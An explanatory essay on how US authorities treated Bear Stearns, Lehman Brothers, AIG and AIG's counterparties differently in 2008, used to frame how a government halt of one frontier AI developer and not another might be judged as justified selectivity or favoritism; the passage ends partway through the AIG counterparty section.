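# Selective treatment of firms in emergency rescues and its risk for AI halts

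## What counts as selective treatment of a firm in an emergency?

During the financial crisis of 2008, US authorities rescued several large financial firms with emergency loans but let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. Critics accused them of favoritism. A government that halts one artificial intelligence (AI) developer and spares another could face the same accusation. A *halt* is an order that stops or restricts the development, release or use of an AI model, and the *overseer* is the ministry, agency or independent body with the power to order one. The most likely targets are *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

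*Selective treatment* means using an emergency power on one firm and not on another in a comparable position, whether or not the difference is justified. The 2008 rescues are useful for studying it because the investigations that followed left a long public record of what each firm received.

| Date (2008) | Firm | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Bear Stearns, an investment bank | A $12.9 billion loan over one weekend |
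| 16 March | Bear Stearns | A promise of central bank money to take on about $30 billion of its assets, so that the bank JPMorgan Chase would buy the firm |
| 15 September | Lehman Brothers, an investment bank | No rescue loan for the parent company, which filed for bankruptcy; loans of $20–28 billion to its New York brokerage until 18 September |
| 16 September | AIG, an insurance group | A credit line of up to $85 billion, in return for a 79.9 percent stake |
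| From 25 November, completed in December | 16 banks that had bought protection from AIG | $26.8 billion in cash, plus collateral they already held: in all, roughly the full face value of $62.1 billion of securities |

Bear Stearns told the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, on 13 March that it expected to run out of money the next day. According to the Fed's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC*, the firm pledged assets worth $13.8 billion for the first loan and repaid it the following Monday. The larger help went through Maiden Lane LLC, a company the Fed's New York branch (the New York Fed) created to buy mortgage-related assets that JPMorgan Chase was wary of taking on. The New York Fed's *Maiden Lane Transactions* puts the public loan to that company at $28.82 billion. JPMorgan Chase lent it another $1.15 billion and would take the first losses.

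The Lehman row needs a qualification. Ball (2016) points out in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, an economist's study of the decision, that not all of Lehman failed on 15 September. The parent company filed for bankruptcy, and most of its subsidiaries followed at once. The New York brokerage stayed open for three more days on Fed loans, until the British bank Barclays bought most of it. So in the same week, the Fed refused support to the parent company but lent to the brokerage.

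AIG's trouble came partly from credit default swaps, insurance-like contracts that guaranteed the value of bundles of debt. Its *counterparties*, the other parties to these contracts, were banks that had bought this protection. As the debt lost value, AIG had to give them more and more collateral. In November a new company, Maiden Lane III, bought the debt from 16 of them at its depressed market price. The banks also kept the collateral and cancelled the contracts. The price and the collateral together came to essentially *par*, the full face value of a security or claim. The banks therefore took no *haircut*, the loss a creditor takes by settling for less than par.

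Firms that were rescued also got different terms. Bear Stearns paid the Fed's ordinary lending rate for banks on its weekend loan, and the Fed took no shares. AIG at first paid 8.5 percentage points above a standard interbank rate and gave up most of its ownership, according to the Federal Reserve's *American International Group (AIG), Maiden Lane II and III*. A rescued firm can therefore still have grounds to complain of selective treatment.

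Two other firms, Citigroup and Bank of America, received tailored guarantees in the following months. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, a 2020 briefing for members of Congress, reports that all the emergency credit was repaid with interest and that the Fed earned more than $30 billion on it. Repayment does not rule out favoritism, because the rescued firms got loans when private lenders would not make them.

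### Who decided, and under what law

The Federal Reserve Board, a federal agency in Washington, authorized the loans. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) lent the money, judged the collateral and dealt with the firms. It is one of twelve regional Reserve Banks, which mix public and private features. The Treasury, the US finance ministry, took part but had no vote.

The Treasury still had a good deal of influence. A chairman's statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 110-974* said that both the Board and the Treasury had approved the Bear Stearns commitment. On Lehman, Ball concludes that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson was the main decision-maker and that Fed officials deferred to him, although the law gave the decision to the Fed alone. If Ball is right, the statute did not bind the person with the most influence over the decision. Anyone looking for favoritism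 therefore has to find out who actually decided, which the legal paperwork may not show.

The legal basis was section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which lets the Fed lend to firms other than banks. Congress added the section in 1932, and by 1936 the Fed had used it to make 123 small loans to businesses, totaling $1.5 million. The Fed then extended no credit to non-banks under it until 2008, so the officials who began using it again had no recent cases to compare their decisions with.

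The text that the Federal Reserve had on its website in August 2008 set these conditions:

- At least five members of the Board had to vote for the loan, in "unusual and exigent circumstances".
- The Reserve Bank had to obtain evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banking institutions.
- The interest rate had to follow the Act's general provision on Reserve Bank rates.
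- The borrower's paper had to be "indorsed or otherwise secured to the satisfaction of the Federal Reserve bank".

Most of the dispute over Lehman concerns the last condition. It did not specify a minimum amount or acceptable kind of collateral, or require the borrower to be solvent; the lender only had to be satisfied with the security. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, asked how officials interpreted this wording. In GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011), a review of the AIG rescue, one Board official described acceptable security as ranging from equity stock to anything with value. The Board's general counsel gave investigators a stricter interpretation, which Ball quotes: "You have to be pretty confident you will be repaid." The statute's wording allowed an official to refuse a firm on the strict reading or lend to the same firm on the loose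 one.

The law did not require officials to write down their reasons either. For the $85 billion AIG credit line, GAO found minutes that covered the collateral but no record of the New York Fed's finding that the loan was secured to its satisfaction. Board officials replied that everyone involved understood the evidence at the time and that emergency loans leave little time to compile files. That is plausible, but without a record an outsider cannot compare the judgment on AIG with the one on Lehman.

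More important for the charge of favoritism, the clause did not require the Fed to treat similar applicants alike. It said that the Board "may" authorize a loan, and it gave no firm a right to one. Refusing Lehman on Sunday and lending to AIG on Tuesday could therefore both be lawful, even if the decisions were inconsistent. Congress narrowed the clause in 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act confined such lending to programs with broad eligibility and required the Treasury Secretary's approval.

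### Selectivity, inconsistency and favoritism

Suppose food poisoning breaks out in a town where a health inspector may close any kitchen on the spot. The inspector closes one restaurant, the Anchor, and leaves another, the Bell, open. If the Anchor's refrigerators have failed and the Bell's are working, the inspector was right to be selective, because closing both would have punished the Bell for no reason.

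Now suppose that the refrigerators have failed in both kitchens, and the inspector gives no reason for sparing the Bell and the file contains none. This is an unexplained inconsistency, but it is favoritism only if the real reason is, say, that the Bell belongs to the inspector's cousin or that the Anchor's owner campaigned against the mayor.

*Selectivity* means choosing between firms. An emergency power should allow it, because firms differ in the risk they pose. *Favoritism* is selective treatment based on who the firm is or whom it knows, rather than on the facts the power is meant to address. It includes punishing an enemy as well as sparing a friend. Unexplained inconsistency can come from haste, error, a change of mind or unclear responsibility. From outside, it looks the same as well-hidden favoritism, which is why the argument about the 2008 rescues has lasted so long.

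A test with three steps helps to sort these cases:

1. Name the *comparator*: a firm similar enough to the one in question that a difference in treatment needs a reason.
2. Name the relevant facts, meaning the ones the power exists to address.
3. Ask whether those facts account for the difference.

The obvious firm to compare with Lehman is Bear Stearns, which the Congressional Research Service calls similar. The relevant facts under section 13(3) are the collateral each firm could offer, its access to other credit and the state of the markets. Officials also gave weight to the damage a failure would do. Public anger about bailouts and a chief executive's friendship with an official are not relevant. If Lehman's collateral was clearly worse than Bear Stearns's, that would explain the difference in treatment. Fed officials maintain that Lehman's collateral was inadequate, but Ball disputes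 this.

A comparison between firms can go wrong in its choice of comparator or its treatment of timing. Comparing Lehman's parent company with Bear Stearns raises a different question from comparing it with Lehman's own New York brokerage. The Fed agreed to lend to AIG one day after Lehman's bankruptcy, and the Dow Jones index had fallen 504 points in between. Officials who reverse themselves after a shock may simply have learned something, so a fair comparison uses what they knew on the day of each decision.

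Treating firms identically can also need a reason when their circumstances differ. AIG's counterparties all received essentially par, although their positions had been very different. GAO calculated that in late October 2008, the collateral each had collected covered anywhere from about 44 percent to about 197 percent of the fall in value of its securities. Getting out of the contracts was probably worth more to a bank with little collateral than to one with more than enough. New York Fed officials agreed that the banks were in different positions, but defended the common terms as the workable way to get them all to sign.

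Sometimes the third step cannot be completed because nobody recorded the facts or they remain secret. A gap in the record is a good reason to demand an explanation from the officials, but it is weak evidence about their motives. To show favoritism, a critic needs a document, a witness, or a pattern in which connected firms did better than unconnected firms in the same condition.

### What a halt can cover

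A rescue benefits a firm but a halt burdens it, so an overseer favors a firm during a halt by leaving it alone.

An investigator can identify the firm favored in a rescue from its loan agreement. In a halt, the order names the firm that was stopped, and the decision to spare a rival may leave no record unless the law requires the overseer to write one.

Halts also differ in what they stop. An order against *training* forbids the developer to start or continue training a new model. The developer mostly loses time, and its position relative to a competitor that keeps training worsens every week. An order against *internal use* forbids the developer's own staff to use an existing model, for instance to write software or run experiments for the next model. Customers might never notice such an order, and an outsider would struggle to find out whether a rival was under a similar one.

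An order against *release* lets the developer keep and study the model but not offer it to the public. The developer loses revenue and customers, who may not come back after switching to another supplier. A restriction on *access* leaves the model available but requires the developer to shut out certain users, such as those in particular countries. This is narrower as written, but a developer that can't reliably tell permitted users from barred ones may have to shut out everyone. The US government imposed restrictions of this general kind in June 2026 on models made by Anthropic, a frontier developer.

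The right firm to compare against depends on the kind of halt. For a training order, it is a developer running a computation of similar scale and purpose. For a release order, it is a developer whose model has similar abilities. For an access restriction, it is a developer that offers a similar model to the same sorts of user. The relevant facts will usually be what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold and how well the company protects it from theft. A developer's criticism of the government is not relevant, and neither is its position as an *incumbent* (a firm already established in a market, which gains when rivals slow down or stay out).

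Agreeing on the facts may be harder in an AI halt than it was in 2008. AIG and its counterparties held contracts that depended on the value of particular securities, and they still differed by $4.3 billion over a portfolio of $71 billion. The danger an AI model poses has no face value or market price. The evidence about it is a set of test results, many from tests that the developer designed and ran itself, and two companies may not have run the same tests.

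## Why was Bear Stearns rescued and Lehman Brothers left to fail?

Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks that held long-term assets, many of them tied to real estate, and funded them with money borrowed for days at a time. Much of it came through *repos* (repurchase agreements), in which a lender provides cash and holds securities worth somewhat more than the loan until the borrower repays. Repo lenders pulled back from Bear Stearns in March 2008 and from Lehman in September, although bankers had assumed that lenders with such good protection would keep lending in a crisis. The Fed lent to Bear Stearns but advised Lehman to file for bankruptcy.

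### The rescue of Bear Stearns

By the end of 2007 Bear Stearns relied on $102 billion of repos, up from $69 billion a year earlier. On Monday 10 March 2008 it still had $18 billion in cash and easily sold securities. By Thursday it had $2 billion, according to Ball, and its executives expected lenders to withdraw another $14 billion of repos. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised the investment banks, had reviewed the firm's liquidity early that month and found no significant issues. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, later told the Senate that supervisors had planned for the loss of unsecured loans, but no one's model had allowed for lenders refusing to lend against good collateral.

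At 5 a.m. on Friday 14 March, Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke, New York Fed President Timothy Geithner and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson planned the $12.9 billion bridge loan. The Fed lent the money through JPMorgan Chase, which could borrow from it in the ordinary way as a commercial bank, while Bear Stearns could not. The loan got the firm through the day, but news of it frightened investors further. The stock fell 47 percent, and all three rating agencies downgraded the firm.

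Over the weekend Geithner and Paulson brokered the sale of Bear Stearns to JPMorgan Chase. JPMorgan offered $2 a share for stock that had traded at $159 less than a year earlier, and later raised the price to $10 to win over shareholders. It also guaranteed Bear Stearns's obligations immediately. This stopped the run because creditors now had to judge only whether JPMorgan would pay, not what Bear Stearns's assets were worth.

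The New York Fed lent Maiden Lane LLC $28.82 billion to take on the real estate assets that JPMorgan Chase did not want. JPMorgan Chase's loan of $1.15 billion would absorb the first losses, and the public bore all the risk beyond that. Leaving interest aside, a $3 billion loss on the assets would have cost JPMorgan Chase $1.15 billion and the New York Fed $1.85 billion.

In a letter to Geithner on 17 March, Paulson gave the Treasury's support to the loan "as appropriate and in the government's interest", and acknowledged that a loss might reduce the profits the New York Fed hands over to the Treasury. *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a Money and Banking commentary by the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, reproduces the letter. Since the Fed passes on its profits anyway, a loss would have cost the Treasury money even without the letter. The letter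 gave the Fed political cover for a risk it had no recent precedent for taking.

Bernanke later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel created by Congress, that his main fear was for the repo market, which he estimated at $2.5 trillion. Without a rescue, he said, lenders would have rushed to sell Bear Stearns's collateral, prices would have dropped, and other investment banks might have lost their funding too.

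That danger did not end with Bear Stearns, so on 16 March the Fed also opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF), which lent cash overnight to the large dealers in Treasury securities, including the investment banks. It took investment-grade securities as collateral, so a dealer whose repo lender pulled out could borrow against the same securities from the Fed. Lehman therefore had a source of emergency cash that Bear Stearns had lacked. In late March, stock analysts at Citigroup recommended Lehman's shares partly because they thought it could borrow more than $200 billion from the PDCF.

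### Lehman's last weekend

Lehman kept expanding in real estate until early 2008. In June it reported a $2.8 billion quarterly loss and raised $6 billion of new capital, but it found no more investors after that. On Tuesday 9 September, investors learned that the Korean Development Bank had ended talks about buying a stake, and Lehman's stock fell from $14 to $8. Ball estimates that Lehman's usable liquidity fell from $22 billion that day to $1.4 billion on Friday.

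Paulson flew to New York on Friday and gathered the heads of the big Wall Street firms at the New York Fed. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Paulson said the government would contribute "not a penny". This was at least partly a bargaining position. *September 2008*, the chapter on the bankruptcy in the Commission's report, describes an internal New York Fed plan to settle on a maximum sum to lend and hide it from the bankers. Geithner later said that any such money depended on finding a willing buyer.

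By Saturday night, a deal seemed to be in place for the British bank Barclays to pay $3 billion for all of Lehman except $40 billion of assets that were hard to sell. A consortium of other banks would finance those assets, the role the New York Fed had played in the Bear Stearns sale.

Barclays's deal to buy Lehman collapsed on Sunday morning over a guarantee. The New York Fed wanted Barclays to stand behind Lehman's obligations immediately, as JPMorgan Chase had done for Bear Stearns. British law required Barclays's shareholders to vote first, which would take 30 to 60 days. The British regulator refused to waive the vote and wanted the New York Fed to give the guarantee instead, which Paulson ruled out. Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, later said he had vetoed the purchase because it would have left British taxpayers underwriting an American bank.

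That afternoon Baxter told Lehman's executives that the parent company should file for bankruptcy by midnight. The Fed would lend only to Lehman's New York brokerage, so it could wind down in an orderly way. Lehman's directors asked Cox and Baxter whether they were directing the company to file. The two conferred and said the decision belonged to the board. When the directors asked again, the two replied that the government had already made its position clear. The company filed at 1:45 on Monday morning.

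### The officials' explanation

Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson say they wanted to save Lehman but had no legal way to. Section 13(3) required security that satisfied the New York Fed. By Sunday, on their account, Lehman's creditors were demanding more cash than its available assets could secure, so a loan large enough to save the firm would have been partly unsecured. Bernanke told the Commission in 2010 that officials could have rescued it only "by breaking the law". A smaller loan would have gone to the creditors who withdrew their money first. Lehman would still have failed, leaving taxpayers with tens of billions of dollars in losses.

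Three Republican appointees to the Commission, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, defended the officials in a dissent, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*. They wrote that critics had to show that officials had a legal and viable alternative, that they knew of it and rejected it, that they were wrong to reject it, and that they had a reason to let Lehman fail. The three had found nobody who could make a plausible case on all four points. They also noted that the same officials intervened for Bear Stearns, for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac a week before Lehman failed, and for AIG just after it failed. They questioned whether those officials would have stood back at the most dangerous moment of the year if they thought they had a choice.

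The dissenters also pointed out that, without a buyer, the Fed would have had to lend an uncapped sum for an indefinite time while Lehman looked for one. Meanwhile, other creditors could have taken full repayment and left.

Bernanke first described letting Lehman fail as a choice, which fits badly with the legal explanation. He testified on 23 September, eight days after the bankruptcy, that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare. Ball notes that he mentioned no problem with collateral until a speech on 7 October. In 2010 he told the Commission that he regretted "not being more straightforward", though an official in a panic has good reason to conceal that the central bank lacks the power to act.

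### Ball's case against the officials

Fed staff studied Lehman's liquidity from March until 13 September, including the option of replacing lost repos with PDCF loans. Ball found little discussion of Lehman's collateral in the surviving record of that work, and none of the legal limits on a loan. The Commission asked Bernanke in a letter for the dollar size of the collateral shortfall, but he did not supply it, and the Fed gave the Commission no written analysis of the shortfall. Baxter testified that the Fed had "never seriously considered" lending to the parent company.

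The surviving emails are mostly about policy and publicity. Patricia Mosser, a senior vice president of the New York Fed, wrote on 10 September that there should be "No more Maiden Lane LLCs". She was worried about *moral hazard*, the tendency of firms and their creditors to take more risk when they expect a rescue. A day earlier, Paulson's chief of staff, Jim Wilkinson, wrote, "I just can't stomach us bailing out lehman." He expected a bailout to look horrible in the press.

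Two pieces of evidence in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's account favor the officials. On Saturday 13 September, Bernanke, Geithner and other senior Fed officials held a call about possibly asking Congress for "other authorities", so they thought they lacked some power, though the Commission does not identify which. On Sunday afternoon, Bernanke wrote to a colleague that his understanding was that private capital together with Fed liquidity support "was not enough" to keep Lehman going. His message is good evidence that he doubted a loan would work, but weaker evidence that he thought a loan was illegal.

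Ball then asks whether a lawful loan was possible. At the end of August, Lehman reported assets of about $600 billion and liabilities of $572 billion, which left $28 billion of equity, the owners' share. It had overstated its assets, by $15 billion to $30 billion according to other financial institutions. Subtracting that leaves equity between minus $2 billion and $13 billion, close to the line between solvency and insolvency.

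Even a solvent firm can lack the cash to pay debts due immediately. To estimate the most that Lehman could have needed, Ball assumes that every creditor who can withdraw funding does so at once and that Lehman can sell no assets. Lehman's adjusted liabilities are about $570 billion, but $115 billion of this is unsecured debt not due for at least a year, so it would need $455 billion. Once it had repaid its secured lenders, it could pledge all $570 billion of its assets to the Fed, $115 billion more than it would need.

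The margin can be written as a formula:

*assets − (liabilities − long-term debt) = equity + long-term debt*

Long-term creditors, who can't demand early repayment, provide the cushion, and negative equity reduces it. At the bottom of Ball's range for equity, the cushion is still $113 billion. At an equity of minus $100 billion it would be only $15 billion, and at minus $200 billion the Fed would be $85 billion short. Lenders also lend less than the full value of collateral. The Fed took 20 percent off the value of many of the securities that Lehman's New York brokerage pledged that week. With the same discount on all $570 billion of assets, Lehman could have borrowed $456 billion, barely enough for the worst case.

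Ball estimates that Lehman would have needed to borrow about $88 billion for some weeks or months, and that it had at least $131 billion of assets that the PDCF would accept as collateral. Even at a discount of almost a third, that collateral would have covered the loan. Ball calls the estimate speculative, but checks it against the $20–28 billion a day that Lehman's New York brokerage alone borrowed after the parent company's bankruptcy.

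Fed officials also closed off the ways Lehman might have used the PDCF. They denied its London brokerage access, and because the parent company in New York had guaranteed the brokerage's debts, a default in London meant the parent would default too. They limited the New York brokerage to pledging assets that were on its own books on Friday 12 September. This "Friday criterion" stopped Lehman from gathering collateral from its other subsidiaries to raise cash for London. Ball found no clear rationale for it.

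Ball thinks officials let Lehman fail partly because of political pressure on Paulson. Critics had attacked Paulson over Bear Stearns and the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and he told colleagues "I can't be Mr. Bailout". Ball also thinks officials underestimated the damage Lehman's failure would do. Bernanke has since said he always knew it would be a catastrophe, but Ball finds this hard to reconcile with what Bernanke and others said shortly before the bankruptcy and at a Fed meeting on 16 September.

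Others support the political part of this account. John Thain, who ran the investment bank Merrill Lynch and took part in the weekend talks, told the Commission that he recalled no discussion of whether officials could legally rescue Lehman: "It was only that they wouldn't." PBS cites a *New York Times* report in which an unnamed source called the outcome "a policy and political decision, not a legal decision". The Commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, said much the same at its hearings, according to HousingWire's *Crisis panel chair*.

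The Commission's majority concluded that officials let Lehman fail for reasons including the lack of a buyer, uncertainty about losses, moral hazard and political reaction, and that they turned to the legal justification afterwards. Only the six Democratic appointees voted for the majority report (R Street Institute, 2018), but Peter Wallison, a Republican appointee who wrote his own dissent, also doubted the legal justification, calling it Bernanke's "first excuse" in Fortune (2015).

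### Was Lehman worth saving?

Ball's strongest critics think Lehman was insolvent as well as short of cash. In *Lehman Died, Bagehot Lives*, Cline and Gagnon (2013) judge that it was probably deeply insolvent, while the firms that officials rescued were arguably solvent and had abundant collateral. They describe Lehman's own collateral as scarce, of doubtful quality and scattered across many affiliates. Money and Banking cites their estimate that Lehman's net worth was between minus $100 billion and minus $200 billion. In the formula above, minus $100 billion nearly wipes out the worst-case margin, and minus $200 billion turns it into a large shortfall.

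Cecchetti and Schoenholtz think Ball's estimate is too optimistic, because Lehman had opened its books to investors around the world and none had bought. Their argument leaves out Barclays, which is a large omission because its deal failed over a guarantee and a shareholder vote. However, Barclays would buy only if others financed $40 billion of the assets, which does not suggest much confidence in them.

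Cecchetti and Schoenholtz also argue that a central bank should refuse to lend to an insolvent firm even when the firm can offer collateral. The central bank's claim on that collateral comes ahead of the bondholders', so the loan lets the creditors who withdraw first get paid at the expense of the rest. They say that elected officials should make that sort of choice in a democracy. The loan also doesn't replace the firm's lost capital. And once people know that the Fed lends to bankrupt firms, they will suspect that every borrower is bankrupt, and healthy firms will avoid borrowing from the Fed.

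This is a good argument about what the law should require, but a less convincing account of what motivated officials. Section 13(3) had no solvency condition in 2008, and Cline and Gagnon say they lack the expertise to judge strict legality. Insolvency would have been a respectable reason to refuse Lehman, and officials could have stated it at the time. The bankers' estimates of $15–30 billion in overvaluation reflected the market's view in September 2008, whereas Cline and Gagnon say that officials followed the rule of lending only to solvent firms "at least in hindsight". The point about scattered collateral can also be used against their argument, because the Friday criterion prevented Lehman from bringing its collateral together.

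The legal scholar Eric Posner argues that officials stretched the law to rescue Bear Stearns and AIG, then cited it as a reason not to rescue Lehman. His view is understandable. Section 13(3) allowed the Fed to lend, but lending to Maiden Lane LLC, a company the New York Fed had created, came close to buying Bear Stearns's assets outright. AIG had to give up control of the company to get its loan. To conclude on 14 September that the law barred a Lehman rescue, officials would have had to read the clause much more strictly than they did for Bear Stearns in March and for AIG on 16 September.

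The Board's own general counsel, Scott Alvarez, did not always favor the strict reading. He testified that lending to Lehman would have been unlawful, but he had also concluded that a demand for full security would "undermine the very purpose" of the section, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Posner's argument concerns consistency. If the Bear Stearns transaction was lawful, the law left room to do something for Lehman. If the law was as strict as officials said in Lehman's case, the other two rescues are hard to defend. This argument holds even if Cline and Gagnon are right about Lehman's finances, but it does not show that a loan to the firm would have been wise.

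### Why AIG got a loan two days later

AIG's executives asked the New York Fed for help on Friday 12 September, when the company had five to ten days of cash left. That evening, the head of Citigroup asked whether the assembled bankers would also discuss AIG, and Geithner answered, "Let's focus on Lehman." According to GAO, the Fed at first rejected assistance for AIG.

On Monday a group led by Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase drew up terms for a $75 billion private loan. The group withdrew that evening, partly because of the panic after Lehman's bankruptcy. On Tuesday the Board authorized the $85 billion credit line. The same day the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that savers had treated as risk-free, cut the value of its shares below a dollar because of losses on Lehman's debt.

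Hennessey and colleagues attribute the reversal to the danger of letting AIG fail. Its collapse would have forced the firms that had bought its protection to record losses and look for new protection in a market already in distress. An unnecessary rescue would waste public money and provoke outrage, but wrongly refusing one might cause the financial system to collapse. The same reasoning, however, applied to Lehman on Sunday. The difference by Tuesday was mostly that officials had seen what happened when a large firm failed.

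In Ball's view, AIG's collateral was no safer than Lehman's. AIG pledged all its assets, including stock in insurance subsidiaries that had no market price and might have been worth less than the loan. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, complained to the Commission that Lehman could have pledged whole businesses too, such as its asset manager Neuberger Berman. The $85 billion did not last long, and the Fed added a credit line of about $38 billion in October. Together with the Treasury, it eventually made up to $182.3 billion available to AIG. Alvarez's standard of being "pretty confident" of repayment must have been hard to apply on 16 September.

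GAO found that the Fed deliberately made AIG's terms more onerous than those of the private lending plan. Walter Bagehot, the nineteenth-century writer on central banking, advised lending freely in a panic to solvent firms, against good collateral and at high rates. His rule supports charging a high rate, so the cheaper loans to other firms look odd, including the weekend loan to Bear Stearns at the ordinary rate for banks.

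Risk accounts for part of the gap. A loan secured on insurance companies is riskier than an overnight loan against securities, so a higher rate made sense. Risk less clearly justified also taking a stake of almost 80 percent. Bear Stearns's shareholders also lost heavily, since $10 a share was about 6 percent of a price the stock had reached within the previous year. But they sold to a private buyer and could vote on the price, while AIG's owners gave up most of their company to the government.

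### Which differences do the facts explain?

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman's parent company | AIG | Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision in 2008 | 14–16 March | 14 September | 16 September | From mid-September |
| Buyer | JPMorgan Chase, with an immediate guarantee | Barclays, unable to give a guarantee for 30–60 days | None | None, though both raised private capital |
| Collateral | Securities, then $30 billion of real estate assets | At least $131 billion eligible for the PDCF, by Ball's estimate; too little, by the officials' account | All assets, including unlisted insurance companies | Securities, including equities and speculative-grade debt |
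| Fed support | Bridge loan, then a long-term loan to Maiden Lane LLC | None | Credit line of up to $85 billion | Loans that peaked at $69 billion and $107 billion |

The presence of a buyer explains much of the difference between Bear Stearns and Lehman. JPMorgan Chase could stop the run on Bear Stearns within hours, which Barclays could not do for Lehman. The Fed withheld from Barclays the sort of financing it had given JPMorgan Chase, but a consortium of banks had agreed to provide the money. The sale failed because British regulators blocked it, which no US official had arranged.

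The lack of a buyer does not explain why officials refused Lehman a loan on Sunday afternoon, when a few weeks of liquidity might have kept Lehman running until the shareholder vote. AIG had no buyer at all and got a loan. Officials can answer that they feared an open-ended commitment to an insolvent firm, and judging by Bernanke's Sunday email, some of them probably did. If so, the decision depended on whether Lehman was solvent, and they should have had an analysis of that to show the Commission.

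The difference in how officials treated Lehman and AIG is easier to defend. Markets were in much worse condition on Tuesday than on Sunday, which gave officials a relevant reason to change their minds, though it doesn't make the earlier decision right.

Lehman's treatment is most difficult to reconcile with that of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Those two were also investment banks facing a run, and they survived on the kind of lending that Ball says would have saved Lehman. On 21 September the Fed opened the PDCF to their London brokerages, a week after refusing Lehman's. The same day it approved their applications to become bank holding companies, which brought closer Fed supervision and reassured creditors. Lehman had proposed the same conversion in the summer, and Geithner had called the idea "gimmicky". The two firms may well have been sounder than Lehman, and the panic gave officials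 a new reason to lend freely. Neither point explains the Friday criterion, which remains the hardest part of the record to justify.

Politics explains much of what these facts do not. To the extent that officials refused Lehman because of public anger, the refusal was improper, but it was not favoritism. The anger came from the rescues of Bear Stearns, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and would have counted against whichever firm needed help next, so Lehman was mainly unlucky in its timing.

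Wallison argues in his dissent that the Bear Stearns rescue led investors to expect the same for every large firm, so Lehman's failure shocked them and made them reconsider the health of all the others. The Commission's majority disagreed with him about most of the crisis, but it also found that inconsistent decisions had added to the panic.

### Did officials let Lehman fail to help its rivals?

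Some critics make the more serious accusation that Lehman's competitors gained from its fall and that officials intended this. Paulson had run Goldman Sachs before he joined the Treasury, and Lehman's failure on 15 September removed one of Goldman's competitors. Barclays bought most of Lehman's New York brokerage out of bankruptcy without taking on the rest of the firm.

But in the days after the bankruptcy, the firms that had supposedly gained from it came close to failing themselves. A later chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report describes how creditors concluded that other large firms might also lack government protection. John Mack, the head of Morgan Stanley, recalled thinking "Now we're the next in line." Bernanke said there was a real chance that even Goldman Sachs would fail. Morgan Stanley's borrowing from the Fed reached $107 billion at the end of September,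 about twice the $55 billion of liquid assets it had held in the middle of the month. Letting Lehman collapse would therefore have been a reckless way to help these firms.

Paulson's efforts to save Lehman that week also suggest that he did not want it to fail. He asked the head of Bank of America to reconsider buying Lehman. He encouraged Barclays to bid, and appealed to Darling when the British regulator balked. He also pressed Lehman's competitors to finance $40 billion of its worst assets.

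JPMorgan Chase was a rival that also had power over Lehman, because it settled Lehman's repos and lent to it during each working day. On 9 September it asked for $5 billion of extra collateral, and two nights later it demanded more in cash by the next morning. When Lehman's treasurer asked what would stop it from asking for still more the following day, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, replied, "Nothing, maybe we will." Lehman's bankruptcy estate later sued, alleging improper threats. JPMorgan Chase said it was protecting itself against a growing exposure, and a frightened creditor would do the same even if it were not a competitor.

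Some evidence shows officials resisting these demands, and none shows officials encouraging them. Over the weekend Alvarez warned colleagues not to tell JPMorgan Chase about the idea of going to Congress, because he did not want to seem to give the bank "cover to screw" Lehman. Patrick Parkinson, a senior Board economist, urged Geithner in crude terms to make JPMorgan keep settling Lehman's repos.

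Personal hostility would count as favoritism even if no rival gained. PBS mentions reports that Paulson disliked or distrusted Fuld, but offers them as one possibility among several. As Lehman's bankruptcy lawyer, Harvey Miller, left the New York Fed on Sunday, he told colleagues, "I don't think they like us", but this was only an impression, formed on a very bad afternoon. Bernanke denied any bias against the firm. Lehman tried to use a connection of its own that day. According to an account that Ball cites, George Walker, a Lehman executive and second cousin of President George W. Bush, phoned the White House and asked to speak to the President, but nobody called him back.

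## Why were AIG's counterparties paid in full?

The September loan kept AIG out of bankruptcy, but AIG needed much of the money to pay the banks on the other side of its credit default swaps. When the New York Fed ended most of those contracts in November 2008, the banks received essentially full face value. Critics called this a "backdoor bailout" of large banks, with the money passing through AIG. The dispute is over whether the New York Fed could have made the banks accept less, and how hard it tried.

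### How the swaps drained AIG

AIG's Financial Products unit began selling credit default swaps in 1998, according to SIGTARP's *AIG Remains in TARP Mini Book*. SIGTARP is the special inspector general for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the Treasury's 2008 bailout fund. The swaps in question covered *collateralized debt obligations* (CDOs), securities backed by pools of other debt, much of it mortgages. A bank that bought a swap paid AIG regular fees, and AIG promised to cover the loss if the CDO defaulted.

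AIG had the top credit rating, AAA, so at first the banks did not ask it to put up collateral. But the contracts let them demand cash later if the insured CDO lost value or a rating agency downgraded AIG. For example, if a bank had insured a CDO with a face value of $100 million and its market price fell to $60 million, the bank could demand $40 million from AIG, even though the CDO had not defaulted and might never do so. If the price then recovered to $80 million, the bank would have to return $20 million.

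Collateral calls used up AIG's cash, which made a downgrade more likely, and a downgrade would let the banks demand more collateral. The parent company had guaranteed the unit's contracts, so it could not escape them by letting the unit fail. By 6 November AIG had drawn about $61 billion of its $85 billion credit line. On 10 November it was due to report a quarterly loss of about $25 billion, and the rating agencies had warned that they would downgrade it unless it announced a solution at the same time.

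GAO describes three solutions that the New York Fed considered. Under one, the banks would have kept their CDOs and swaps, and a company backed by the Fed would have replaced AIG as the seller of protection. Officials thought they lacked the legal authority to give such a guarantee. In *Public Disclosure As A Last Resort* (2010), Republicans on the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform were skeptical, because the Fed had protected other firms' assets against losses during the crisis.

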